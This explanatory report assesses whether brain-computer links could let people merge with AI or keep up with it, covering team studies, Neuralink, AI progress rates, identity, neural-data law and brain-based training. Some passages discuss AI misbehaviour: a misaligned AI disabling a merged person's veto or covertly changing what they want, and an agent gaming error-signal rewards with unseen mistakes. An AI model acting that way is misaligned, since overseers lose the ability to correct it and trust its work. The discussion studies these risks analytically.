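Jiang questions what counts as sending a thought. The brain prepares words a person decides not to say and actions they cancel. A better implant would pick up more of these, so the user would have to select and confirm what they meant. The time this takes could become the new bottleneck. But confirming can be much quicker than describing. The witness might take several minutes to describe a nose and only a moment to see that a picture of it is wrong.

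An experiment could test the idea by asking people to remember unfamiliar faces or invent simple designs, then try to convey them in a fixed time. They would sometimes use the implant and sometimes speak, sketch and correct pictures from an image generator. Someone who had not seen the faces or designs would try to pick each one out of a large set. The comparison has to include the image generator because it also lets people show what they mean by rejecting wrong pictures.

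Picking the right face out of a million conveys about 20 bits. To beat the 39 bits per second that Coupé and colleagues found for speech, the implant would have to get a new face right roughly every half-second. The images would also have to come from memory or imagination. If the person were still looking at the face, the implant might only be copying the signal from their eyes, which a camera could do better.

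An implant that took ten seconds to convey each face would manage only two bits per second, less than a cursor implant, but it would be very useful if people had no other way to convey those faces. It would show that a link can carry things that words cannot, without showing that people have a fast stream of thought that a better connection could carry, as premise 3 requires.

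## Whether a joined human and AI could compete with AI alone

Even with a perfect link, the human in a pair would have to contribute enough to make up for the delay they cause. People still add a lot to today's AI systems, mostly by choosing goals and catching mistakes. But if AI comes to do every part of a job better, a human who stays involved will only slow it down, and niplav warns that such pairs could lose to AI alone.

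### How a person slows the pair

Suppose a project takes someone 100 hours. They hand 90 hours of it to an AI that works 100 times as fast, and the AI finishes that part in 54 minutes. The remaining work still takes them 10 hours, so the project takes 10.9 hours, about a ninth of the original time. The AI alone could have done the whole project in one hour.

The general formula is

*S* = 1 ÷ (*h*/*k* + (1 − *h*)/*m*)

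*S* is the speed-up of the whole project, and *h* is the share of the original working time that stays with the person. A link makes the person *k* times as fast, and the AI does the rest of the work *m* times as fast as a person would. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Arrangement | *h* | *k* | *m* | Speed-up |
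|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person keeps a tenth of the work, no link | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 9 |
| The same, with an infinitely fast AI | 0.1 | 1 | No limit | 10 |
| The same as the first row, with a link that doubles the person's speed | 0.1 | 2 | 100 | 17 |
| Person keeps a twentieth of the work, no link | 0.05 | 1 | 100 | 17 |
| AI does everything | 0 | – | 100 | 100 |

Even if a link doubled the person's speed, which would be a large gain, the pair would still take six times as long as the AI alone. To match the AI's time, the person would also have to work 100 times as fast. It is hard to imagine a faster connection achieving that, because it would not reduce the time the person spends thinking.

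The person could also get the same gain in speed without surgery by handing half of their remaining work to the AI. A company in a hurry would probably choose that and then do it again, and each handover would leave the person with less to decide.

niplav adds that advanced AI may come to think in concepts that people don't have. Somebody or something would then have to translate them into human terms, which would make the human share of the work slower still.

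The formula assumes that the person and the AI take turns. Someone who checks one project while the AI works on the next wastes less of the AI's time, but can still check only a limited number of projects a week. The formula also measures only speed, not quality. Waiting ten hours for a person to check a bridge design is well worth it if they discover that the bridge would collapse, so the value of including a person depends heavily on whether they improve what the AI produces.

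### What experiments on human-AI teams have found

Chess is the usual example of a human-computer partnership that worked for a while. After world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted games in which players could consult chess programs. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament of this kind against grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the programs. Chess programs have since become so strong that it is hard to see what a human partner adds. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to choose a move, nearly every game now ends in a draw.

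Few jobs are as well defined as chess, so broader evidence is more useful. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, update a review of experiments that they published in 2024. In the 2024 review, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores vary) above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

That average combined opposite results, depending on which partner was stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team beat both partners by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was stronger. Teams also tended to lose ground on decisions and gain on creative work. The 2024 review is now mostly of historical interest, because many of its experiments used simple classification programs. Its overall result was also less firm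 than it looked, since the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear effect in either direction, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025).

The 2026 update covers only generative AI and includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted ones. Only 171 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the team scored 0.35 standard deviations below the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The margin of error for that gap runs from 0.18 to 0.52, so teams have not clearly got worse since 2024, but they have not improved either.

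These numbers warrant some caution because results varied enormously between experiments. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage. The analysis also excludes work that has not passed peer review, so many of the AI systems in it are probably well behind the best current ones.

A person working with an AI can always match its performance by accepting its answers. Teams do worse than the AI alone when people misjudge when to step in. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several ways this happens. People accept a wrong answer because the system seems authoritative, reject a right one because they don't understand it, or stop paying attention after a long run of good answers. A brain link could deliver the AI's answer sooner, but the person would still have to judge whether to trust it.

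Teams of people and AI came closer to outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone when each handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory and does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. Still, it fits poorly with the case for merging, because it supports giving people and AI separate jobs rather than blending them into a single agent.

### Where people still add value

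Margondai and colleagues find that people keep an advantage over AI in long projects, unfamiliar problems, learning from few examples and knowing when they might be wrong. People also do far better in the physical world, where robots complete only 12% of real household tasks. Much of this evidence concerns AI models released between 2023 and 2025, and several of the gaps have narrowed since.

A more recent test suggests that human judgement about results is still valuable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Someone who can recognise that finished research is bad adds a great deal, and can communicate that judgement in one sentence.

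None of these contributions obviously requires an implant. A person needs time to judge a result and hands to do housework. Where people check an AI's work poorly, better evidence about what the AI did would probably help more than a faster way to approve or reject it.

People may also lose the skills that make them useful partners. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced doctors who began using AI during colonoscopies. When the doctors later worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before they began using AI. Critics note that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, so the doctors' skills may not have declined.

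### Brain links that share control with AI

Some brain links already divide the work between a person and an AI system. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) describes one that Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, built using a scalp cap. A decoder turned the cap's weak signals into rough directions of movement, and an AI "copilot" predicted the user's target and helped them reach it. A man paralysed from the waist down hit targets with a cursor at 3.9 times his rate without the copilot, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. Three participants without paralysis improved 2.1-fold.

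The researchers also had participants use a robotic arm to move blocks onto crosses marked on a table. A camera located the blocks and crosses. Once the user had steered the arm to within 2.54 centimetres of a block or cross, the copilot picked up or put down the block. The paralysed man moved a single block to its target in none of 32 attempts without this help and in 10 of 32 with it. The other three participants succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts without it and 63 of 80 with it.

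In a longer test, he had to move four blocks in a set order. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he took about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it. Four blocks can be picked up in 24 orders and matched to four crosses in 24 ways, so there are 576 possible sequences, and choosing one takes about nine bits. The AI's designers had already supplied the rest of the plan by specifying that the job was to put blocks on crosses.

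The man made the important choices and the AI did the part he couldn't, but this depended on the AI correctly inferring what he wanted. An early version of the arm also used his direction of movement to infer which block he wanted, and it once picked up the wrong one. Twice it failed to put a block down on a cross he had reached. The researchers had also tried the system with two other people with paralysis for a day each, but left them out of the main experiments because the cap did not pick up strong enough signals. The results therefore do not show how many paralysed people could use the system.

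Choosing words raises harder questions than choosing blocks. In November 2024, Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, became the third person to receive a Neuralink implant. t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt* reports that Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, suggests replies for him and drafted some of the answers he posted online. This makes him faster, but readers can't tell which phrases are his. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* points out that a reply he described as typed "straight from my brain" contained several long dashes, which chatbots use often. If he reads each draft and sends only what he means, the message is still his in an important sense, as a letter belongs to the person who signs it, but a tired user might approve a draft that is only close to what he means.

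Neuralink's late-2026 prototype hands still more of the work to AI. The participant thinks "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and a Grok agent takes control of his computer to carry out the task. Engineers built this and seven other features during 72 hours at his home, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*. Another feature detects when he is trying to speak, so he no longer has to press a button to start and stop the decoder.

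Most of the gain from using the Grok agent through a Neuralink implant comes from the agent, although Neuralink presents it as an early example of what a faster link between brain and computer makes possible. The request "Book the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday morning" is nine words long and would take about seven seconds at the 75 words a minute that Neuralink claims for one participant. The agent might then spend several minutes searching, comparing and filling in forms, which the person would otherwise have had to do.

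Directing an AI agent through a brain-computer link is a real gain in independence for someone who cannot move or speak. It is poor evidence for merging, because the person does less of the work than someone using an ordinary mouse. The person's control depends on being able to see what the agent is doing and stop it in time.

### AI's pace and neurotechnology's pace

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks an AI can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested three years later.

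Margondai and colleagues cite METR's older estimate that the horizon doubles every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months.

The measure has serious limits. A 50% success rate is too low for most unsupervised work, and at 80% the horizon is roughly a quarter as long. The measure also relies on software tasks with clear goals, which AI handles better than messier jobs. METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the chart can't show whether the newest models are still on the trend.

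AI companies also report that their systems are doing more of the research used to build new ones. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. OpenAI announced that month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern" for tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. Both companies benefit from seeming ahead, but even a weaker version of their claims would mean that AI's role in research is changing over months.

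Implant research moves more slowly than AI research. Neuralink first put its device in a person in January 2024. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, recorded after the second operation, Musk said he hoped for ten participants by the end of that year, but the third didn't have his operation until November. By November 2026 there were more than 30 participants, and the implants still had 1,024 electrodes. Other groups work on a smaller scale. *Caregivers in implantable brain-computer interface research* found that 47 of 78 studies of implanted devices had a single participant.

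Part of the delay is unavoidable, because six months of testing can't show whether an implant will last ten years. Anne Vanhoestenberghe, a specialist in implantable devices at King's College London, told Fortune (2024) that true success depends on how stable the link is over time and how much it benefits the user.

Bloomberg's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) reports that Neuralink hopes to implant its device in a healthy person by 2030. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months from the end of 2026, it would grow about 500-fold by then. That trend could easily break, but even if AI improved at a tenth of that rate, the first healthy user would be trying an early implant alongside AI systems much stronger than today's.

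### How long an advantage would last

niplav considers a link that makes people twice as good at supervising AI. If the AI then becomes twice as capable, the advantage is gone. The link improves human performance by a fixed factor, while AI keeps improving, and niplav calls this the central reason for not taking BCIs seriously as a way to make AI safe.

The time gained by improving human ability is the AI's doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the improvement. If the AI's time horizon doubles every four months, a twofold improvement gains four months and a tenfold improvement gains about 13. These figures assume that an AI with twice the time horizon is twice as hard to supervise, which nobody has shown. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. Where that holds, a modest improvement in human ability could gain much more time.

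Shulman reaches a similar conclusion, though his is an informed guess rather than a calculation. He thinks the available kinds of human enhancement would let people keep up with human-level AI for a few weeks or months at most. AI research would keep improving the machine half of the pair while the brain stayed much the same, until the pair was effectively an AI system. His estimate depends on AI improving very quickly once it can do its own research.

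Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, uses a simple model to examine whether a person with a brain link could keep up with AI. Kitamura assumes that AI ability grows exponentially and that a brain link can add any amount of computing power to a person. In the model, though, the person can truly consent only to what their own brain has processed, and that capacity stays fixed. Past a certain date, the pair can keep up only by acting in ways the person has not truly agreed to. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the model contains no data, but it shows why a pair could grow more powerful while the human in it had less and less say. Kitamura's remedy is to attach lab-grown brain tissue as well, which is assumed to be able to expand without limit.

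On the website for If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares compare enhanced people to cyborg horses. They argue that engineers could in principle build a part-mechanical horse as fast as a racing car, but that nobody could have built one with the technology of 1908, when Ford's Model T appeared, even with a head start of two to twenty years. They add that a person might learn to control ten computers at once by thought, while an AI controlled a million, ten thousand times faster.

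The analogy is persuasive about the order in which the technologies will arrive, because building a fast machine from scratch is usually easier than rebuilding an animal. It is less helpful about control. Cars replaced horses, but people learned to drive cars without having to run as fast as them. Whether people could steer a superintelligence in the same way is a separate dispute.

### Could people still catch up?

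AI might progress more slowly than its makers expect. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation around 2050, provided it arrives this century. The institute says recent test results suggest its experts are underestimating progress. Even 2050 might be too soon for brain-computer links to be ready. At the fastest historical growth rate cited earlier, electrodes would by then record about 100,000 neurons at once, or one in every 860,000 in the brain.

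AI could also speed up neurotechnology. It already shortens decoder calibration, and it might design better electrodes or plan safer operations. But the bottleneck formula applies here too, because patients have to live with an implant before anyone knows how it ages in the body. Suppose a new device takes ten years to develop, five of them spent following patients. Even if AI finished everything else overnight, the device would still take five years.

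Links developed with AI's help would also probably come too late, because an AI able to transform brain science within a few years would already be the kind of system people hoped the links would help them keep up with. They would have to trust it to design a device for their own heads. Shulman thinks advanced AI could quickly develop ways to run a copy of a human mind on a computer, which would probably be more powerful than any link. But by then people would have had to make the first such AI safe without a link.

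A deliberate pause in AI development would change the comparison most. Yudkowsky and Soares want both a halt and work on enhancing people, because they think smarter humans might find a way out of the danger even though they could never match a superintelligence. The pause would have to be long, because the number of recorded neurons doubles every 5.2 years and a tenfold increase therefore takes about 17 years. If governments can stop AI for that long, then the merging argument's first premise, that nobody will stop it, is false.

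AI would start to pull ahead again once development resumed, so enhanced people would need to use the pause well. Shulman thinks enhancement would be valuable mainly for improving early decisions, such as how to make the first very capable systems safe. People who got those decisions right would have less reason to worry about keeping up afterwards.

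## What a two-way link would do to a person's independence

A link that made people faster could still make them worse at overseeing AI. Someone who checks an AI's work is useful because they can disagree with it, and a device that lets the AI act on their brain could weaken that ability. A two-way link would also give the company that runs it, and perhaps an employer, power over the user. Some philosophers doubt that a person who merged completely with AI would survive.

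### Why an overseer has to be independent

A second check helps only if it catches mistakes that the first one missed. As an invented example, suppose an AI draws up 1,000 plans, 50 of them harmful, and a person who reviews them misses one harmful plan in ten. Five harmful plans get through. If a link makes the person see the plans much as the AI does, so that they miss nine in ten, 45 get through, even if the person reads faster and feels more confident than before.

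The Conversation gives the example of an airport guard whose implant scans passing faces and flags possible threats. Image-recognition systems can make absurd mistakes, such as taking a person for a bicycle, when someone changes a picture by less than 1%. A guard who looks at the traveller separately will probably notice the mistake. But if the implant's result were part of what the guard perceives, the mistake might feel like something the guard had seen.

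### Reading only, or reading and writing

A read-only link could show an AI what a person means to say and, as the inner-speech experiments suggest, some of what they rehearse silently. niplav thinks the main danger is that the AI would learn about human psychology more quickly. It could then choose more persuasive words, but those words would still have to reach the person through their eyes or ears.

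A read-write link lets the system change brain activity as well as read it. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, Shulman (2023) argues against giving an advanced AI this kind of access if you don't trust it. If he is also right that a helpful AI will understand ordinary speech, a read-write link does little for safety, because people shouldn't give that access to an AI they distrust and can simply talk to one they trust.

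This objection applies when an AI chooses for itself what to send to the brain, so not every read-write device raises it. The robotic arm that restored a sense of touch both read from its user's brain and wrote to it, but engineers had decided in advance what each signal would mean.

niplav argues that a misaligned AI would have a reason to disable the veto. The same reasoning applies to any merged person who can interfere with the AI's goals. Changing what the person wants would work as well as shutting them out, and would be harder to notice, because the person would still seem to be in charge and would sincerely approve of the result. niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned or does not pursue its goals as far as it can.

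Nobody knows whether advanced AI will be that single-minded, and a system with weaker ambitions would have less reason to influence its user. But supporters offer merging as protection against dangerous AI, so it has to work when the AI is dangerous.

Designers could restrict the link to sending a few bits to one small region of the brain. niplav accepts that this would limit the AI's access, but notes that it would also make the link less useful, and doubts that brain regions are separate enough to contain the effects. Today's implants cannot put an opinion in someone's head, so the danger lies with future devices. But merging would also require future devices, and a link capable of joining a person's mind to a machine could probably affect their judgement too.

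### Don't screens already influence people?

Supporters of merging can reply that AI needs no implant to influence people. Altman's examples of the merge were phones and social media feeds. If a chatbot can talk an overseer into approving a bad plan, avoiding an implant will not guarantee the overseer's independence.

This is true, so refusing a link is not enough for good oversight. But a link could still make matters worse. niplav argues that people have had to deal with manipulation through speech throughout their evolution, while nothing has prepared the brain for hostile signals sent directly to its neurons. The argument is plausible, but it rests on general reasoning about evolution, not an experiment, and people's defences against spoken manipulation are themselves unreliable.

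A better reason is that other people can check words. An overseer who receives a persuasive message can reread it the next morning, show it to a colleague or ask a different AI to criticise it. The overseer could keep a record of every pulse from an implant, but that record would be much harder to interpret. Because brains do not share a format, a colleague could not test whether the pulses were misleading by receiving the same ones.

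People can walk away from a screen. An implant can have an off switch, but the switch offers less protection if the stimulation affects whether the person wants to use it.

### Would the person survive the merge?

In *The Future of the Mind*, the philosopher Susan Schneider imagines someone who adds a chip to improve their working memory, adds another years later to connect to the internet, and keeps going. She asks at what point the person would stop being themselves. If they did stop, the procedure would have replaced them with someone else instead of enhancing them.

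Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, develop the argument with an imaginary product called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Whether the customer survives depends on what a person is, and philosophers disagree:

| View of what a person is | Would the customer survive Merge? |
|---|---|
| A brain and body | No, because the procedure replaces the brain |
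| A soul or other non-physical thing | Only if the soul stays with the new system |
| A continuing set of memories, beliefs and character traits | Possibly, if the procedure preserves enough of them |
| Nothing, because the self is an illusion | There was no lasting self to lose |

Many supporters of merging hold a version of the third view, psychological continuity, and compare the mind to software that can run on different hardware. Ray Kurzweil points out that the brain constantly replaces its molecules, and compares himself to the pattern water makes as it flows past rocks. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a person is a particular collection of atoms. It is less effective against the view that a person must be made of living brain tissue, since natural turnover replaces that tissue with more living tissue.

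Schneider's main objection to the software view is that software can be copied. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, retells a novel in which Jake Sullivan, who has a fatal brain condition, pays a company to scan his mind into an android. The scan works, but Jake climbs out of the machine still ill. The android has his memories and believes it is Jake. If having the right pattern were enough to be Jake, there would be two of him.

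One way to repair the view is to require both the right pattern and an unbroken path through space and time, which Jake has and the android doesn't. But then scanning a mind into a computer cannot save anyone's life.

The objection is strong against scanning but weaker against gradual replacement inside the head. If surgeons replaced one small group of neurons at a time, there would be one body with one continuous history, and no second Jake. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued, more radically, that people should care about whether their memories, intentions and character continue, rather than whether they remain the same person. Someone who accepts this might not mind that Merge ends their identity in the strict sense.

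Another reply comes from the extended-mind thesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Their fictional Otto has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. They argue that the notebook is part of his mind. By the same reasoning, an implant could be part of its user. Turner and Schneider think memory aids might even strengthen psychological continuity by bringing back experiences the person would otherwise forget.

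But Otto's notebook has no goals and does not change its own entries. An AI that decided what to remind him of, or reworded what he had written, would be more like a companion who does his remembering for him. Turner and Schneider raise a related worry about the view that people make themselves who they are by telling their own life stories. If a device assembles that story, it may be closer to a biography than an autobiography.

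No experiment is likely to settle whether the person survives. Schneider thinks patients could report a loss of consciousness if a chip failed to do the work of the tissue it replaced. They could not report a loss of identity, because a perfect copy would sincerely say that it was the original. She and Turner therefore want regulators to make sellers explain the dispute to customers, much as clinics offer counselling before genetic tests, and they tentatively advise against devices that replace brain tissue.

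This argument has little bearing on today's implants, because they sit beside the brain's cells and leave nearly all of them in place. It matters most for merging by gradual replacement, which is the version most likely to produce an AI with human values. Supporters of that version would be asking people to accept a risk of death that nobody knows how to measure.

### What people with implants report

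Patients' accounts can show whether a device changes how people feel about themselves. Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) followed 29 people with Parkinson's disease who received deep brain stimulation. Their movement improved, but some said they no longer felt like themselves. Stimulation may not be the only cause, because a sudden recovery from a long illness can also be disorienting.

Gilbert and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people with epilepsy whose implants had warned them of coming seizures. Some felt more confident and in control, while others found the experience distressing. One woman came to regard the device as part of herself. These implants only read brain activity, so a device can affect someone's sense of who they are without stimulating the brain. The sample is too small to show how common such reactions are.

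### Dependence, pressure and unequal access

The woman with epilepsy had to give up her implant after its maker ran out of money. Like the Argus II users whose supplier withdrew support, she had come to depend on a company that could not keep supporting its device. A merged person would depend on their supplier for much more, since a failed update or an unpaid subscription could take away part of their memory or reasoning. Even a supplier that stayed in business would have power over the user, because it could change how the AI behaved without the user noticing.

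Turner and Schneider also worry that schools, employers or governments might require enhancements and use them to track people. Supporters of enhancement usually insist that it should be optional, but that is harder to guarantee when refusing means losing a job. Some investors in Merge Labs already expect this kind of pressure.

Some employers already monitor workers' brains with devices that need no surgery. Lost Coast Outpost's *Would You Trust Your Boss With Data About Your Brain?* (2026) describes headbands that check whether truck drivers and miners are alert. A Chinese power company has reportedly sent workers home because of readings from sensors in their hats. Keeping an exhausted driver off the road is a good use of the technology, but the same kind of data might reveal depression, and an employer could use it to decide whom to hire or dismiss.

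Turner and Schneider expect that if only rich people could afford the best links, a gap in intellectual ability would follow the gap in wealth. Cheap or free links would narrow the gap in ability but make it harder to refuse a link. Oversight would be safer if some capable people remained unlinked, so that a fault in one company's system could not affect everyone who was supposed to catch it.

### What the law protects

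Most new laws in this area deal with neural data, meaning information recorded from the nervous system. In its 2025 Recommendation, UNESCO asks for stronger protection of neural data and any other data that can reveal a person's mental state. As ETV Bharat's *UNESCO Recognises Neural Data As Sensitive. What Does It Mean For India?* (2026) explains, the Recommendation is not binding, and each country has to decide how to put it into effect. India's data rules, issued two days after the Recommendation, do not give neural data its own category.

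Chile has gone further by amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 the country's Supreme Court ordered the American headset maker Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that handle neural data unfairly or deceptively, but only case by case, and it cannot regulate medical devices. The MIND Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would direct the FTC to study neural data and recommend protections, but would not itself give people new rights.

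Five states have passed their own laws:

| State and year | Part of the nervous system covered | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Central and peripheral | Treats neural data as sensitive, but only if a company uses it or means to use it for identification |
| California, 2024 | Central and peripheral | Adds neural data to the sensitive information protected by consumer privacy law |
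| Connecticut, 2025 | Central only | Restricts processing, and requires consent for sale or targeted advertising |
| Montana, 2025 | Central and peripheral | Requires express consent for collection, marketing, research use and disclosure |
| Vermont, 2026 | Central only | Requires consent, limits use to what the original purpose reasonably needs, and requires consent for sale |

The definitions greatly affect what each law covers. Colorado's law, as quoted in Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*, is limited to data used for identification, which might exclude a headset that estimates its wearer's mood without trying to identify them. The Connecticut and Vermont laws refer to the central nervous system, which is the brain and spinal cord, so they might not cover a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm. Montana's law excludes information inferred from physical signs of neural activity, according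 to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026).

Vermont's law, which takes effect in January 2028, sets unusually strict limits on what companies can do with a user's consent. *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, explains that a company that collects brain data for a focus-training app could not license it to drug researchers just because the user had agreed to the collection. It is unclear whether a company could get around this by listing many purposes at the start. Users cannot sue under the law. It also exempts health information that federal medical privacy rules already cover, so it may not apply to many implants that patients receive through hospitals.

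Consent is a weak protection for brain data because people cannot choose which signals their brains produce or foresee what later software will infer from them. Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar* reports that the UK's data regulator put these questions to a panel of 20 members of the public in 2026. The panel wanted companies to explain every use clearly and ask people to opt in, and it favoured a new legal category for brain data.

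A ban can protect workers who are in no position to refuse. In August 2026, California's legislature passed AB 1883, a bill to stop employers from using AI tools to collect workers' neural data or monitor their emotions. HR Dive reports that the bill makes an exception for safety. The next month, the governor vetoed a wider bill that would have banned the sale of sensitive information, including location and biometric data. He called the categorical ban "a step too far" (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*).

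In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2026) argues that even good neural-data laws would not be enough to protect mental privacy, because companies can infer a lot about people's mental lives from other data. He wants much broader changes to how the law regulates personal information. He is right that someone's messages and searches can reveal more than a scalp recording, though better implants could narrow that difference.

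Privacy laws also do little about writing to the brain, which is the greater threat to an overseer's independence. Another Vermont bill, H.814, would originally have barred electronic devices from bypassing a person's conscious decisions without consent. Cooley reports that legislators removed the ban before passing the bill in May 2026. The final version recognises a right to protection from neurotechnological interventions but gives nobody a way to enforce it, and calls for a state council to recommend further protections by January 2027.

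## Smaller roles for neurotechnology in making AI safe

Neurotechnology might make AI safer without joining anyone to a machine. Developers could train AI on brain recordings, borrow safer designs from neuroscience, or enhance the people who work on AI safety. None of these approaches requires giving an AI the power to change an overseer's brain. So far there is little evidence that they work. Using brain data has sometimes improved an AI's performance, but no experiment has shown that it makes the AI's goals safer.

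### Brain recordings as training data

Long credits most of his proposals for using brain data to conversations with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger.

One proposal is to train language models to imitate people using their brain signals as well as their writing. A language model learns to predict the words people write, but it may produce those words through a very different process. Developers could train it to predict a person's brain signals along with their sentences, in the hope that it would think more as people do. They could instead give it the brain signals and have it predict only the sentences, though machine learning is not usually set up that way.

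Brain signals could also provide a more detailed measure of approval. A yes-or-no rating of an AI's answer conveys at most one bit. A brain recording might show that someone found the answer convincing, funny and slightly distasteful, whereas few people could report a dozen such reactions separately. But people can rate an answer from 1 to 10 with one click, which conveys up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Long leaves open whether brain signals would be much better than such a rating.

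His other proposal is to use brain data to help AI learn what people value. Someone who refuses a second drink may care about their health, their money or the drive home, and brain data might rule out some of these explanations. Long says little about how this would work, because it depends on how the brain represents values. If it did work, an AI could have less reason to accept correction, because it would be less unsure about what people want, even though its predictions might still be wrong.

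All of this depends on knowing what a brain signal means. Researchers could show people something funny or disgusting, ask how they feel, and train a decoder to match the brain recordings to the answers. But the decoder would learn from people's reports, including any mistakes in them. Several regions involved in emotion also lie too deep in the brain for a cap worn on the scalp to pick up much of their activity.

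Behaviour is a cheap alternative to brain recordings as a source of data. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, argues that brain recordings are worth collecting only if they provide more information for the money or reveal something that behaviour cannot. In its survey of decoding rates, the highest for functional MRI is about 7 bits per second, which yields about 12,500 bits in half an hour. An average typist produces about 7,200 bits in that time, and an infrared headset, at 0.078 bits per second, yields about 140. The comparison is rough, because the scanner and headset rates count only what a decoder recovered in a set task and the recordings may contain more. Even so, a headset would have to provide something very unusual to be worth using.

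### Robots that learn from a person's sense of error

When people see a mistake, their brains produce a brief response called an error-related potential, which a scalp cap can detect. The response is involuntary, so a person can give feedback without stopping to speak or press a button, as *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) points out.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI agent that learned to handle objects. A decoder used scalp recordings to estimate the probability that an observer would see the agent's current action as a mistake. Software turned this estimate into a reward and added it to the reward for completing the task. The researchers tried five weights for the brain-based reward.

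| Weight of brain-based reward | Success rate | Path efficiency | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0.64 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 0.65 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 0.71 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 0.77 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.73 | 1.9 |

The success rate rose by 15 percentage points at the best setting, but the spread of results within each setting was 32 to 45 points, so the gain is uncertain. Picking the best of five settings afterwards also makes the gain look larger. Collisions, the closest thing here to a measure of safety, did not clearly fall. Three of the five settings produced more collisions than training without brain signals, and the setting with the fewest collisions also had the lowest success rate.

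Many earlier systems also had to be calibrated for each user, which made them hard to use widely. Some researchers are turning to infrared headsets because electrical signals from the scalp are brief and easily disturbed. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) proposes using headset readings as feedback that requires little instruction. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses them to adjust a robot's rewards, its estimates of how good each action is, and which past examples it learns from most. But these headsets track blood oxygen, which takes seconds to respond, so it may be hard to tell which action a reading corresponds to.

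A bigger problem for safety is that the error signal appears only when the person notices a mistake. An agent rewarded for avoiding the signal can therefore earn rewards by making mistakes that nobody sees. The method could help a robot learn to put a cup down where its user wants, but it gives little protection against an AI whose work people cannot judge.

### Training language models on brain scans

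The most direct test of whether brain data improves language models' moral judgement found no benefit. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) used existing functional MRI scans of people who had read about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each one on a four-point scale. They trained language models to predict this brain activity, to answer commonsense questions from a moral reasoning test called ETHICS, or both.

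Adding the scans made no consistent difference to the test scores. The model RoBERTa-large averaged 80.6% with the scans and 79.0% without them. DeBERTa-v2-xlarge averaged 52.9% with them and 64.1% without, though these averages came from only nine and three training runs, respectively. The models' internal activity did not become significantly more brain-like either. For DeBERTa, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity was 0.271 before the extra training and 0.273 after training on both scans and test questions.

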